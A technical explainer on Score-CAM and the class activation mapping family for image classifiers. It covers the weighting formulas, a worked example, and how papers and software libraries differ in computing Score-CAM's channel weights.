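# Score-CAM and perturbation-based class activation mapping

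## Background: how a network's activation maps become a heatmap

Score-CAM is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given an image and a class, it produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that raised the classifier's score for that class. Developers use such heatmaps to check, for example, whether a network that labels a photograph "cow" responds to the animal or the grass around it. Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Score-CAM* (2019). It belongs to a family called class activation mapping, or CAM, whose best-known member is Grad-CAM. Every method in the family builds its heatmap from values the network already computes to produce its output.

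### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers learned during training. The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the input values beneath them, adds the products and applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$, which replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter produces a grid of values called an activation map, which is high where the filter's pattern occurs and zero where it does not. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, each with its own activation map, and the next layer takes the whole stack as input.

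The patterns depend on the layer's depth. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected strong activations back into pixels and found corners and colour edges in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire keyboards and dogs in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background. A high activation therefore shows that a pattern is present, but the pattern may be unrelated to the class in question.

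ResNet-50, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), takes, for example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer turns the image into 64 activation maps of 112 by 112. The maps then become smaller and more numerous, and the last stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. Each cell in these final maps corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much wider part of the image because earlier layers combine neighbouring cells.

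After the last stage the network averages each map, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer combines these into 1,000 scores, one per class. Such a raw score is a logit. A final function, softmax, converts the logits $y^c$ into class probabilities that add up to one:

$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{y^{c'}}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 10 and 8. A class's probability can therefore rise while its own logit stays the same, if the other logits fall.

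Running an image through the network is called a forward pass, and for ResNet-50 it takes 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations. A backward pass starts from a single score and can compute its derivative with respect to any intermediate value, which is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. Training depends on these derivatives, which together form the gradient, and some explanation methods also use them.

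### The common formula and the original CAM

Let $A^k$ be the activation map of channel $k$ in some chosen layer, the target layer, and let $c$ be the target class, the one whose score needs explaining. The heatmap is then

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The result has the size of an activation map, 7 by 7 for ResNet-50, and interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image. The softness of these heatmaps comes from that enlargement: 49 values cover more than 50,000 pixels.

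Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, including recent extensions to transformers, a newer type of network that works on image patches. They found that most share this formula but differ in how they estimate the weight, where they take the maps from and how they evaluate the outcome. The methods closest to Score-CAM differ mainly in how they estimate the weight.

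The target layer is usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reasoned in *Grad-CAM* that this layer offers the best compromise because its maps respond to object parts and still retain positions, which later layers discard. As they moved to shallower layers, the heatmaps became worse at locating objects.

They also tested the formula without the ReLU. The share of images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, on which a box drawn around the hottest region failed to match the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Activation maps in these networks contain no negative values, so a cell of the sum can be negative only if some weights are negative, and such cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. The test measured how well the heatmap locates objects, which doesn't establish whether it reflects what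 the network used.

The original CAM read its weights directly from the network instead of estimating them. It depends on global average pooling (GAP), the averaging step described above for ResNet-50. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed GAP in *Network In Network* (2013) to make networks easier to interpret and to prevent overfitting. Networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, which use a separate parameter to connect each output to each cell of every map. These layers tended to overfit and made it hard to trace a class back to particular maps. Lin and colleagues gave each class its own activation map and used the map's average, which requires no parameters, as the class's score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, replacing the fully connected layer with GAP lowered the test error from 11.59% to 10.41%.

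Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that GAP also makes the logit easy to take apart. With $Z$ cells per map, and with $w_k^c$ for the linear layer's parameter connecting channel $k$ to class $c$, the logit is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

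The expression in brackets is a value for each location $(i,j)$, and these values form the CAM heatmap. In other words $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$. For this type of network the heatmap is an exact division of the logit among the cells: average the cells and the logit comes back. (Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero, since it has no location and hardly affects the classification. Their formula also has no ReLU, which came with later methods.)

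The derivation requires a network in which GAP and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has that form. AlexNet and VGG, two widely used networks of the period, did not, so Zhou and colleagues removed their fully connected layers, added a new convolutional layer followed by GAP, and trained the resulting networks further on 1.3 million images. This usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell further, with its error rising from 42.6% to 51.1%, until they added two more convolutional layers. Another drawback is that the heatmap describes the modified network rather than the original.

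### Grad-CAM: a weight for any head

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for rebuilding. In place of a parameter of the linear layer, Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each cell of an activation map and averages over the cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

This quantity exists as long as everything after the target layer is differentiable. The score does not have to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to image-captioning and visual question-answering networks. Computing it takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, from the logit down to the target layer.

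On a network with a GAP head the two methods agree. Differentiating the logit above with respect to one cell gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

which is the same at every location. The average over locations is then $w_k^c/Z$ as well, so Grad-CAM's weight is CAM's weight divided by the number of cells, 49 in the case of ResNet-50. The divisor is the same for all channels and disappears once the heatmap is rescaled for display. Sources differ on this constant for a trivial reason: Zhou and colleagues wrote GAP as a sum instead of a mean, and under that convention the two weights are equal.

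This agreement does not hold for any other head. If several fully connected layers with ReLUs follow the target layer, as in VGG, the derivative varies from cell to cell and from image to image, and averaging it replaces a complicated function with a single slope per channel. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a partial linearization of the later layers. The cells of the heatmap are no longer guaranteed to add up to the logit. Score-CAM starts from a more basic objection, that a slope may not be a good measure of importance.

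Grad-CAM improved on CAM more in generality than in localisation. On ImageNet with VGG-16, its localisation error for the top predicted class was 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt network. When the top five predictions were counted, CAM did slightly better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. But rebuilding the network for CAM raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

Grad-CAM's plain average gives a small weight to a pattern that covers few cells, so a second dog in the picture or the tail of a snake fades from the heatmap. To correct this, *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) keeps only the positive derivatives and gives each location its own coefficient, computed from second and third derivatives. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found weaknesses in the derivation of those coefficients and showed that the method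 is almost identical to Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero.

### Explanation by perturbation

The family also builds on a technique older than CAM, which alters part of the image, runs the network again and records how the score changes. This technique requires no knowledge of the network's interior. Each run on an altered input is a query.

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image step by step and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which gives a map of where covering the image lowers that probability most. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. In a picture of a car, the strongest activation map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive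 to the wheel. Here the strength of an activation map was a poor guide to its importance for the class, which is why the choice of weight for each map matters so much.

Occlusion measures actual changes in the score, so Selvaraju and colleagues used it as the reference when they examined how well Grad-CAM reflects the network. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak, so a gradient-based heatmap and an occlusion map of the same image may look different.

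The grey square also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose its size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a trade-off between sharp and smooth maps. The method also requires running the network many times, since a 64-pixel square moving 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions inside a 224-pixel image. Finally, the square covers only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either may leave the score for "dog" almost unchanged, and then neither appears important.

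Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dealt with this last problem by hiding many places at once, at random. A mask $M$ assigns every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying the image $X$ by it pixel by pixel, written $X \odot M$, gives a masked image in which some regions remain and others go dark. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average class probability over masks that keep it:

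$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X\odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The right-hand side adds up $N$ sampled masks, each weighted by the probability $f$ for the image under that mask. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[M]$, the average value of a mask at that pixel, corrects for how often the pixel stays visible.

Drawing each pixel of the mask independently would work badly because there are $2^{224\times224}$ such masks, far too many to sample well, and speckled images can change a network's output erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues instead drew a grid of 7 by 7 cells, set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal chance, enlarged the grid to 256 by 256 by interpolation and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset. The enlargement blurs the edges of the cells and produces values between 0 and 1. Interpreting $S(\lambda)$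 as the mean prediction with the pixel included is therefore exact only if one ignores that step, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

RISE uses only the input and output of a classifier, so it works for networks of any design, but it requires many queries. It used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, where one heatmap takes about 30 trillion operations. Some heatmaps were still noisy, partly because a few thousand masks are a small sample. Petsiuk and colleagues left choosing fewer masks more intelligently to future work.

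*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) places Grad-CAM among the methods that use a network's internal states and RISE among the black-box methods, but both compute a weighted sum of grids. RISE generates its grids at random, without regard to the image's content, and finds the weights by experiment, while Grad-CAM uses the network's activation maps, which follow the content, and takes the weights from a gradient. RISE's random grids are 7 by 7, the same size as the 2,048 activation maps that ResNet-50 computes for each image. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods by using the activation maps as masks and weighting each map by the class score of the masked image.

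## Score-CAM step by step

Score-CAM runs the network once on the original image to collect the activation maps, then once more for each map to find its weight. Wang and colleagues set out the procedure in short pseudocode. Most of the steps are simple, but the paper's definition, pseudocode and explanatory text differ on how to convert scores into weights. The software libraries that offer Score-CAM also differ on this step.

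### From activation maps to masked images

During the forward pass on the original image, Score-CAM stores every activation map $A^k$ of the target layer. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells. Any other convolutional layer can be the target layer.

Interpolation then enlarges each map to the size of the image, written $\mathrm{Up}(A^k)$, and a linear rescaling brings its values into the range from 0 to 1:

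$$s(A)=\frac{A-\min A}{\max A-\min A}$$

The function $s$ rescales the enlarged map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which gives the mask $H^k=s(\mathrm{Up}(A^k))$. Wang and colleagues also considered masks that contain only zeros and ones, but thought these were a poor fit when the object of interest is a region rather than a single pixel.

The rescaling discards the map's strength. Maps that peak at 0.2 and at 20 both produce masks that peak at 1, so Score-CAM tests a faint response to a pattern as fully as a strong one. Strength affects the result only at the end, when Score-CAM adds up the maps.

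Score-CAM next multiplies the image by each mask, as RISE does with its random masks. Wang and colleagues subtract ImageNet's average colour from their images beforehand, so a fully masked pixel becomes medium grey rather than black. Each masked image then goes through the network, which requires 512 queries for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

### Channel-wise increase of confidence

The score of a masked image means little until one knows what the network would give an image with nothing in it. Wang and colleagues therefore compare it with the score of a baseline image $X_b$. They start from a single entry of the input: take the baseline, replace one entry with its value from the real input, and record how much the output changes. They call this change the increase of confidence. (Their formula for it multiplies the baseline, not the input, by the vector that selects the entry. With an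 all-zero baseline the answer would always be zero, so the verbal description must be the intended one.)

Replacing the single entry with the region that an activation map marks gives the channel-wise increase of confidence, or CIC:

$$C(A^k)=f^c(X\odot H^k)-f^c(X_b)$$

Here $f^c$ is the network's score for the target class. A map has a high CIC if showing the network only the region it marks raises the score well above the baseline's. Measuring importance by keeping only what a map marks is called retention. CIC is easy to confuse with "Increase in Confidence", a test from the Grad-CAM++ paper. That test applies to a finished heatmap, whereas CIC applies to one activation map while the heatmap is being built.

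The paper defines Score-CAM using the CIC as the weight in the formula common to the CAM family, $\alpha_k^c=C(A^k)$. The sum runs over the original activation maps, at their original size and strength. Score-CAM uses the masks only to obtain the network's scores for the masked images, whereas RISE sums the masks themselves.

The pseudocode contains one operation that the definition lacks. Writing $S_k$ for the CIC of map $k$, it computes

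$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

This is the softmax function again, but applied to one class's scores from many forward passes, one per channel, instead of all classes' logits from a single pass. According to a comment in the pseudocode, its purpose is to make the weights add up to 1, but it matters more than that purpose suggests.

### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a dog at the upper left, a ball at the upper right and grass along the bottom, and the target class is "dog". The target layer has only three channels, and each map has four cells:

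$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The map $A^1$ responds mainly to the dog, $A^2$ to the ball and $A^3$ to the grass. Rescaling divides the dog and ball maps by 4 and the grass map by 2, so all three masks peak at 1 although the grass map was only half as strong. (Enlargement is left aside here, since it only smooths the masks.)

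Let the logits for "dog" be 6 for the image under the dog mask, 4 under the ball mask and 3 under the grass mask. Their exponentials are about 403, 55 and 20, which add up to 478. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The upper left cell of the heatmap is then $0.84\times4\approx3.38$, and the whole heatmap is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.38&1.30\\0.93&0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

The dog's cell is more than twice as hot as any other, as one would hope.

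Now let the same three masked images receive logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7. The dog mask still scores highest and the order of the maps has not changed. But the weights are now 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and the heatmap is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.56&1.67\\0.97&0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

The hottest cell has moved to the ball. A plain average of the three maps, which uses no information about the class, would give similar values of 1.33 and 1.67 in the upper row and 1.00 in both lower cells. If another class's logits were also close to one another under the three masks, its heatmap would look much the same, because an average of the activation maps does not depend on the class. The user would have no warning of this, because software stretches the displayed heatmap to the full colour range, which makes small differences between cells look as vivid as large ones.

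The softmax concentrates weight less in a real network than in a three-channel example. In ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels, suppose one masked image scores 3 logits higher than the others, which all score the same. Its map gets about 20 times the weight of any other map, but less than 1% of the total. To get half of the total weight, it would need a lead of about 7.6 logits, the natural logarithm of 2,047. The lead needed for a given share of the weight therefore grows with the number of channels, which is unrelated to the image's content.

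In one measurement on a trained network, the weights did not flatten out in this way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, studied CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. The version they used has 3,072 channels in its last convolutional layer. They measured how much each activation map overlapped the box annotators had drawn around the labelled object, then averaged these overlaps using each method's weights. The average was 0.0380 with equal weights, 0.0390 with Grad-CAM's and 0.0881 with Score-CAM's. Score-CAM's softmax weights were therefore far from uniform, and they favoured maps that overlapped more with the object. On a related measure, the average overlap was 0.145 for a map picked at random and 0.76 for the best map, so choosing maps well could make a large difference. These results come from one network, and CLIP's scores may be spread differently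 from an ordinary classifier's logits.

### What the softmax across channels changes

Score-CAM's pseudocode subtracts the baseline score from every masked image's score before it applies the softmax. This subtraction has no effect. Let $b=f^c(X_b)$ and let $y_k$ be the score of the image under mask $k$. Then

$$\frac{\exp(y_k-b)}{\sum_j\exp(y_j-b)}=\frac{\exp(-b)\exp(y_k)}{\exp(-b)\sum_j\exp(y_j)}=\frac{\exp(y_k)}{\sum_j\exp(y_j)}$$

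The weights would be the same whether the baseline were black, grey, a blurred copy of the photograph or a picture of something else, which is why the worked example above did not mention a baseline.

The weights in the pseudocode therefore no longer measure an increase in confidence. Suppose the blank baseline image gets a logit of 3.5 for "dog". The grass mask, with a logit of 3, then has a CIC of −0.5, meaning that the network gives "dog" a lower logit when shown the grass than when shown the blank image. The paper's definition would subtract the grass map from the heatmap, but the softmax gives it a weight of 0.04 and adds it. If all three masked images had scored below the baseline, the weights would still add up to 1, and the heatmap would show the region that lowered the logit least as if it were evidence for the class.

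Score-CAM's pseudocode computes the weights with an exponential, so they are always positive and no map can count against the class. In Grad-CAM, the final ReLU zeroes the cells where maps with negative weights dominate. The ReLU changes nothing in Score-CAM when the activations are non-negative, because their weighted sum is also non-negative. It could matter only if the target layer can output negative values.

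Positive weights also guarantee some heat wherever any activation map is active, even in places the rest of the network ignores. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this with a modified VGG-16 whose final maps had 14 rows. They permanently set to zero all connections from the lowest nine rows to the fully connected layers, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-five accuracy on ImageNet. When they placed a second object of the same class in the blind strip, CAM-type heatmaps marked parts of it as important. They attribute this to the use of a single weight for a whole map, which Score-CAM shares with Grad-CAM. Softmax weights are always positive, so maps cannot cancel each other in the strip, as they may with gradient-based weights, which can be negative.

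### Logit or probability: the paper's own wording

The paper describes the function $f$ in the CIC formula in two ways. Its notation section defines the network's output as a probability distribution over classes, which makes CIC a difference between class probabilities. But a comment in the pseudocode calls $f^c$ the logit of the target class.

The explanatory text on normalisation leaves this ambiguous. Wang and colleagues argue there that each forward pass is independent and the size of its raw scores is unpredictable, so a "post-softmax" value measures relevance better than a "pre-softmax" one. In writing on classifiers, those terms usually mean class probability and logit, but here they might instead refer to the softmax across channels, the only one in the accompanying pseudocode, which would give different weights.

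Wang and colleagues support the argument with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. With raw logits as weights, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers both animals. With post-softmax weights it covers only the cat, although the network assigns the dog a much higher probability. The worked example suggests an explanation. Raw logits of 6, 4 and 3 would give the dog map only twice the weight of the grass map, so unrelated maps contribute a lot to the sum. The softmax across channels raises this ratio to 20. Class probabilities can also sharpen the contrast, so we can't tell from the picture which softmax was used.

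Later papers differ on this question. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, summarises Score-CAM as a softmax over the target-class logits of all channels, and Chen and colleagues likewise write a softmax across channels with no baseline. *Poly-CAM* (2022) defines CIC as a change in the class probability, the network's softmax output. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the class probability of the masked input directly as the weight, without a baseline or a second softmax. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) uses the difference from the baseline score as the weight, and the baseline may be the input image itself. With that baseline and no softmax to cancel it, a map gets a positive weight only if its masked image scores higher than the unmasked input.

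### What the libraries compute

Few users write Score-CAM from scratch. Wang and colleagues' code repository links to six other implementations, and the better-known ones are divided in their source code the same way the papers are.

TorchCAM, a PyTorch library, follows the pseudocode most closely. In Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, the program takes the network's raw output for each masked image, subtracts a baseline score and applies a softmax across channels. A comment in the code describes the scores as softmax probabilities, but the program applies no softmax across classes. The baseline is unusual because it is the score of the unmasked image. On its own, this would reverse the meaning of CIC, which would measure how far the score falls short of the full image's. But the softmax across channels cancels the baseline, so the weights are exactly the same as with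 a blank image. TorchCAM also rescales each map before enlarging it instead of afterwards, which changes the masks very slightly.

A copy of pytorch-grad-cam's Score-CAM file hosted on Hugging Face omits the baseline. It takes the output the user selected for each masked image, normally the logit, and applies the softmax across channels. For the same network, the weights it computes should match TorchCAM's, apart from the effect of the small difference in the masks.

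InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, instead multiplies each activation map by the class probability of the corresponding masked image and adds up the products. It uses no baseline and no softmax across channels, so the weights do not add up to 1. The final ReLU is in the file but disabled, which is harmless because probabilities are never negative.

The TensorFlow library tf-keras-vis also has no baseline and no softmax across channels. It applies a softmax across classes to the network's output and uses the target class's value as the weight. If the network outputs logits, the weight is the ordinary class probability, as in InterpretDL. But many TensorFlow classifiers end in a softmax layer and already output probabilities. According to the library's documentation, users should replace such a layer with a linear one for every visualisation method except Score-CAM. Users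 who follow this advice keep the softmax layer for Score-CAM, so the class scores pass through a softmax twice.

The earlier example of the dog, the ball and the grass shows how much these choices matter. We assume that the network has just one other class, with a logit of 5 in every run, and that the blank baseline image gets a logit of 3.5 for "dog". Each entry lists the weights of the dog, ball and grass maps in that order.

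| Rule for the weight | Logits 6, 4, 3 | Logits 6.0, 5.8, 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax across channels, applied to logits | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 |
| Logit minus baseline logit | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 |
| Class probability minus baseline probability | 0.55, 0.09, −0.06 | 0.55, 0.51, 0.49 |
| Class probability | 0.73, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.73, 0.69, 0.67 |
| Softmax across classes, applied twice | 0.61, 0.39, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.59, 0.58 |
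| Softmax across channels, applied to class probabilities | 0.46, 0.29, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |

Since the display rescales every heatmap, only the proportions within a table entry matter. With logits of 6, 4 and 3, the dog map outweighs the grass map by a factor of 20 under the softmax across channels, by a factor of 6 with plain class probabilities, and by a factor of less than 2 when the softmax across classes is applied twice. The grass counts against the dog only under the rules that subtract a baseline and don't use a softmax across channels. For example, with the logit differences from the table, the lower right cell of the heatmap is $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$, which the ReLU sets to zero. Close logits produce nearly equal weights under every rule, so this weakness is not specific to the softmax across channels.

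It is easy to produce the combination in the table's last row by accident. This happens when someone follows the pseudocode with the paper's notation, in which $f$ outputs probabilities, or gives TorchCAM or pytorch-grad-cam a network with a built-in softmax layer. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their exponentials lie between 1 and about 2.72, so no map can receive more than about 2.72 times the weight of any other, however different the masked images are. With 2,048 channels, the result is close to a plain average of the maps. The same limit applies to the double softmax across classes in tf-keras-vis, whatever the number of classes.

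The class probabilities depend on the logit assumed for the rival class. If that logit were 0 instead of 5, the dog's probabilities under the three masks would be 0.998, 0.982 and 0.953, so the weights would be nearly equal even though the dog's logits are widely spread. If it were 12, all three probabilities would be tiny, but their proportions would almost match the 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 given by the softmax across channels. A library that weights by probability and one that applies the softmax across channels to logits can therefore produce similar heatmaps for a class the network assigns a low probability, and quite different ones for a class it assigns a high probability. In a real network, the rival's logit would also change from mask to mask, which affects the class probability but not the softmax across channels.

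In an extreme case reported to the developers of tf-keras-vis, amirro1 (2024), in *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally*, described a heatmap that looked like an equal mixture of all activation maps. The scores of the masked images varied, but the line of code containing the softmax turned every weight into 1. The report's scoring function reads the network's output at index 0. If that was the only output, as in many yes-or-no classifiers, every weight had to be 1, because a softmax over a single number is always 1. The heatmap would have looked clean but contained no information about the network's decision beyond where its last layer was active.

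Libraries also differ in whether they add up the original maps or the rescaled ones. The MATLAB version described in MathWorks' *Explainable AI with Score-CAM* applies the weights to the rescaled maps, so a faint map counts as much as a strong one. In the worked example, this doubles the grass map relative to the other two. With logits of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.7, the heatmap's lower row would rise from 0.97 and 0.90 to 1.55 and 1.48, almost level with the dog's 1.56.

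Implementations also differ in how they handle channels that do not respond to the image. If a map is zero everywhere, its maximum equals its minimum, and the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. InterpretDL leaves such a map as it is, and tf-keras-vis adds a tiny constant to the divisor. Either way, the mask is zero throughout and the network receives a blank image. The map still gets a weight, but multiplying that weight by zero adds nothing to the heatmap. The Hugging Face copy of pytorch-grad-cam has no such safeguard, so the undefined value passes through the network into the list of scores. Because the softmax divides by a sum over all channels, one such channel makes every weight undefined.

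## Whether a gradient measures importance

Wang and colleagues justify Score-CAM's many queries by arguing against gradient-based weights. They claim that gradients vanish where a network is saturated, so an important map may get almost no weight. They also claim that a map with a large Grad-CAM weight may raise the class score less than a map with a small one, a problem they call false confidence. In their view, importance means total contribution compared with a baseline, as in CIC, whereas a gradient measures only local sensitivity. They conclude that the weights should come from forward passes.

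### Saturation

A function is saturated where its output has levelled off, so small changes in the input barely affect it. The usual example is the sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At an input of 6, its output is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If the slope were constant, setting the input to 0 would lower the output by about 0.015. The output instead falls by about 0.5, because $\sigma(0)=0.5$.

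The convolutional networks discussed here use ReLUs rather than sigmoids in their inner layers, but ReLUs have a flat region too. For example, a network can use two ordinary layers to compute $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

Sigmoids do appear at the end of the network. With two classes, the softmax probability of the first is $\sigma(y^1-y^2)$, so the example above describes a network whose target logit leads by 6. For any number of classes, the derivative of the class probability with respect to a single activation $a$ is

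$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial a}=p^c\sum_{c'\neq c}p^{c'}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial a}\right)$$

If the network gives class $c$ a probability close to one, every other probability is close to zero, and so is the derivative. Cai gives the example of an axolotl image that ResNet-18 classified correctly with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it used the logit but not when it used the class probability.

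Small derivatives do no harm if they shrink all the weights by the same factor, because rescaling the heatmap for display undoes the change. With two classes, the factor $p^1p^2$ is the same for every map. The axolotl heatmap probably failed because networks normally use single-precision numbers, which round $1-10^{-15}$ to 1. Saturation inside the network is a more serious problem because it can hide the effect of one map and not another.

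Saturation at the softmax is a fault of some Grad-CAM implementations rather than of the method itself, which Selvaraju and colleagues defined with the logit. Wang and colleagues' notation defines Grad-CAM with the class probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found Grad-CAM implementations that use probabilities, and suggested logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) also describes gradients that vanish as a class score nears 100%, and addresses the problem by accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

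Logits can level off too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled images from black to full intensity and recorded the output of an Inception network. For most images the output had saturated by 20% of full intensity, and the logit of the top class also flattened. Inception networks end in GAP and a linear layer, neither of which can saturate, so the flattening must come from earlier layers. Grad-CAM's backward pass does not reach those layers if its target is the last convolutional layer.

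With a global average pooling (GAP) head, Grad-CAM's slope for map $k$ is the constant $w_k^c/Z$, so setting the map to zero lowers the logit by exactly the amount predicted from the slope. ResNet-50 has this head, so Wang and colleagues' first premise is false for it when the target layer is the last convolutional layer.

In VGG-16 and AlexNet, fully connected layers with ReLUs lie between the target layer and the logit, so saturation is possible. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) introduced Ablation-CAM, which weights each map by how much the score drops when that map is set to zero. They show four photographs, each containing two classes, that saturate VGG-16's output for one of the two classes, and in which Grad-CAM also highlights the other. They chose these examples and do not say how common such cases are. Their wider comparison fits the argument, since Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM perform almost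 equally on ResNet-50 but Ablation-CAM does better on VGG-16 and AlexNet.

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, examined how far ReLU networks depart from linearity. If ReLUs are a network's only nonlinear elements, its logit equals the sum of each activation times its slope, plus a remainder from the layers' constant terms. Removing a map can also switch some later ReLUs on or off, so the slope predicts the change in the logit less accurately. Fu and colleagues measured the remainder and the error from this switching on 1,000 images, in the last spatial layers of five networks including AlexNet and VGG-16, and found that both were small on average.

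This weakens the case against gradients even for VGG-16, but perhaps not by much. Fu and colleagues give the second error in logits, averaged over the maps, and one map's share of the logit is also small. If a logit of 15 is spread over VGG-16's 512 maps, the average share is about 0.03. An error of a few hundredths would be negligible next to the logit but as large as a typical map's contribution.

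### False confidence

To test Grad-CAM's weights, Wang and colleagues picked activation maps at random, used them as masks and recorded the target score of each masked image. In their published example, three maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the largest weight marked an animal's head, yet its masked image raised the score least. They suggest that vanishing gradients or averaging gradients over the map may be responsible. They say such cases are easy to find, but give no count.

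The test ranks maps by the score of the masked image, which is also how Score-CAM ranks them, so Score-CAM can never show false confidence on it. A different test, such as removing each map and measuring the drop in the logit, could favour Grad-CAM's ranking. With a GAP head and the last layer as target, Grad-CAM's weights times the activations predict that drop exactly, so any disagreement between the two methods would count against Score-CAM.

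The test also compares weights alone, although the heatmap multiplies each weight by the map's activations. A map with a weight of 0.035 and a mean activation of 1 adds an average of 0.035 to the heatmap, while a map with a weight of 0.021 and a mean activation of 2 adds 0.042. A larger Grad-CAM weight therefore implies that each unit of the map's activation matters more, but not necessarily that the whole map matters more in this image.

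Averaging the gradients can nevertheless produce poor weights. Take a map with two cells, whose activations are 4 and 0 and whose slopes are 2 and −2. The average slope is 0, so Grad-CAM ignores the map, although the slopes predict that removing it would lower the logit by 8. Fu and colleagues' method, XGrad-CAM, averages the slopes in proportion to the activations:

$$\alpha_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i',j'}A_{i'j'}^k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

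The inactive cell no longer counts and the weight becomes 2. This solves the averaging problem and needs only one backward pass, but it does not help if saturation has made the slopes misleading.

### Slope and total contribution

A gradient measures how the score would change if a pattern were slightly stronger, while a total contribution measures how much higher the score is than it would be without the pattern, so it depends on a baseline. Total contribution seems closer to what people want from a heatmap. Wang and colleagues are right that a gradient alone does not provide it, but Grad-CAM also multiplies the gradient by the activation. This product estimates the activation's total contribution relative to a baseline of zero, and the estimate is exact with a GAP head.

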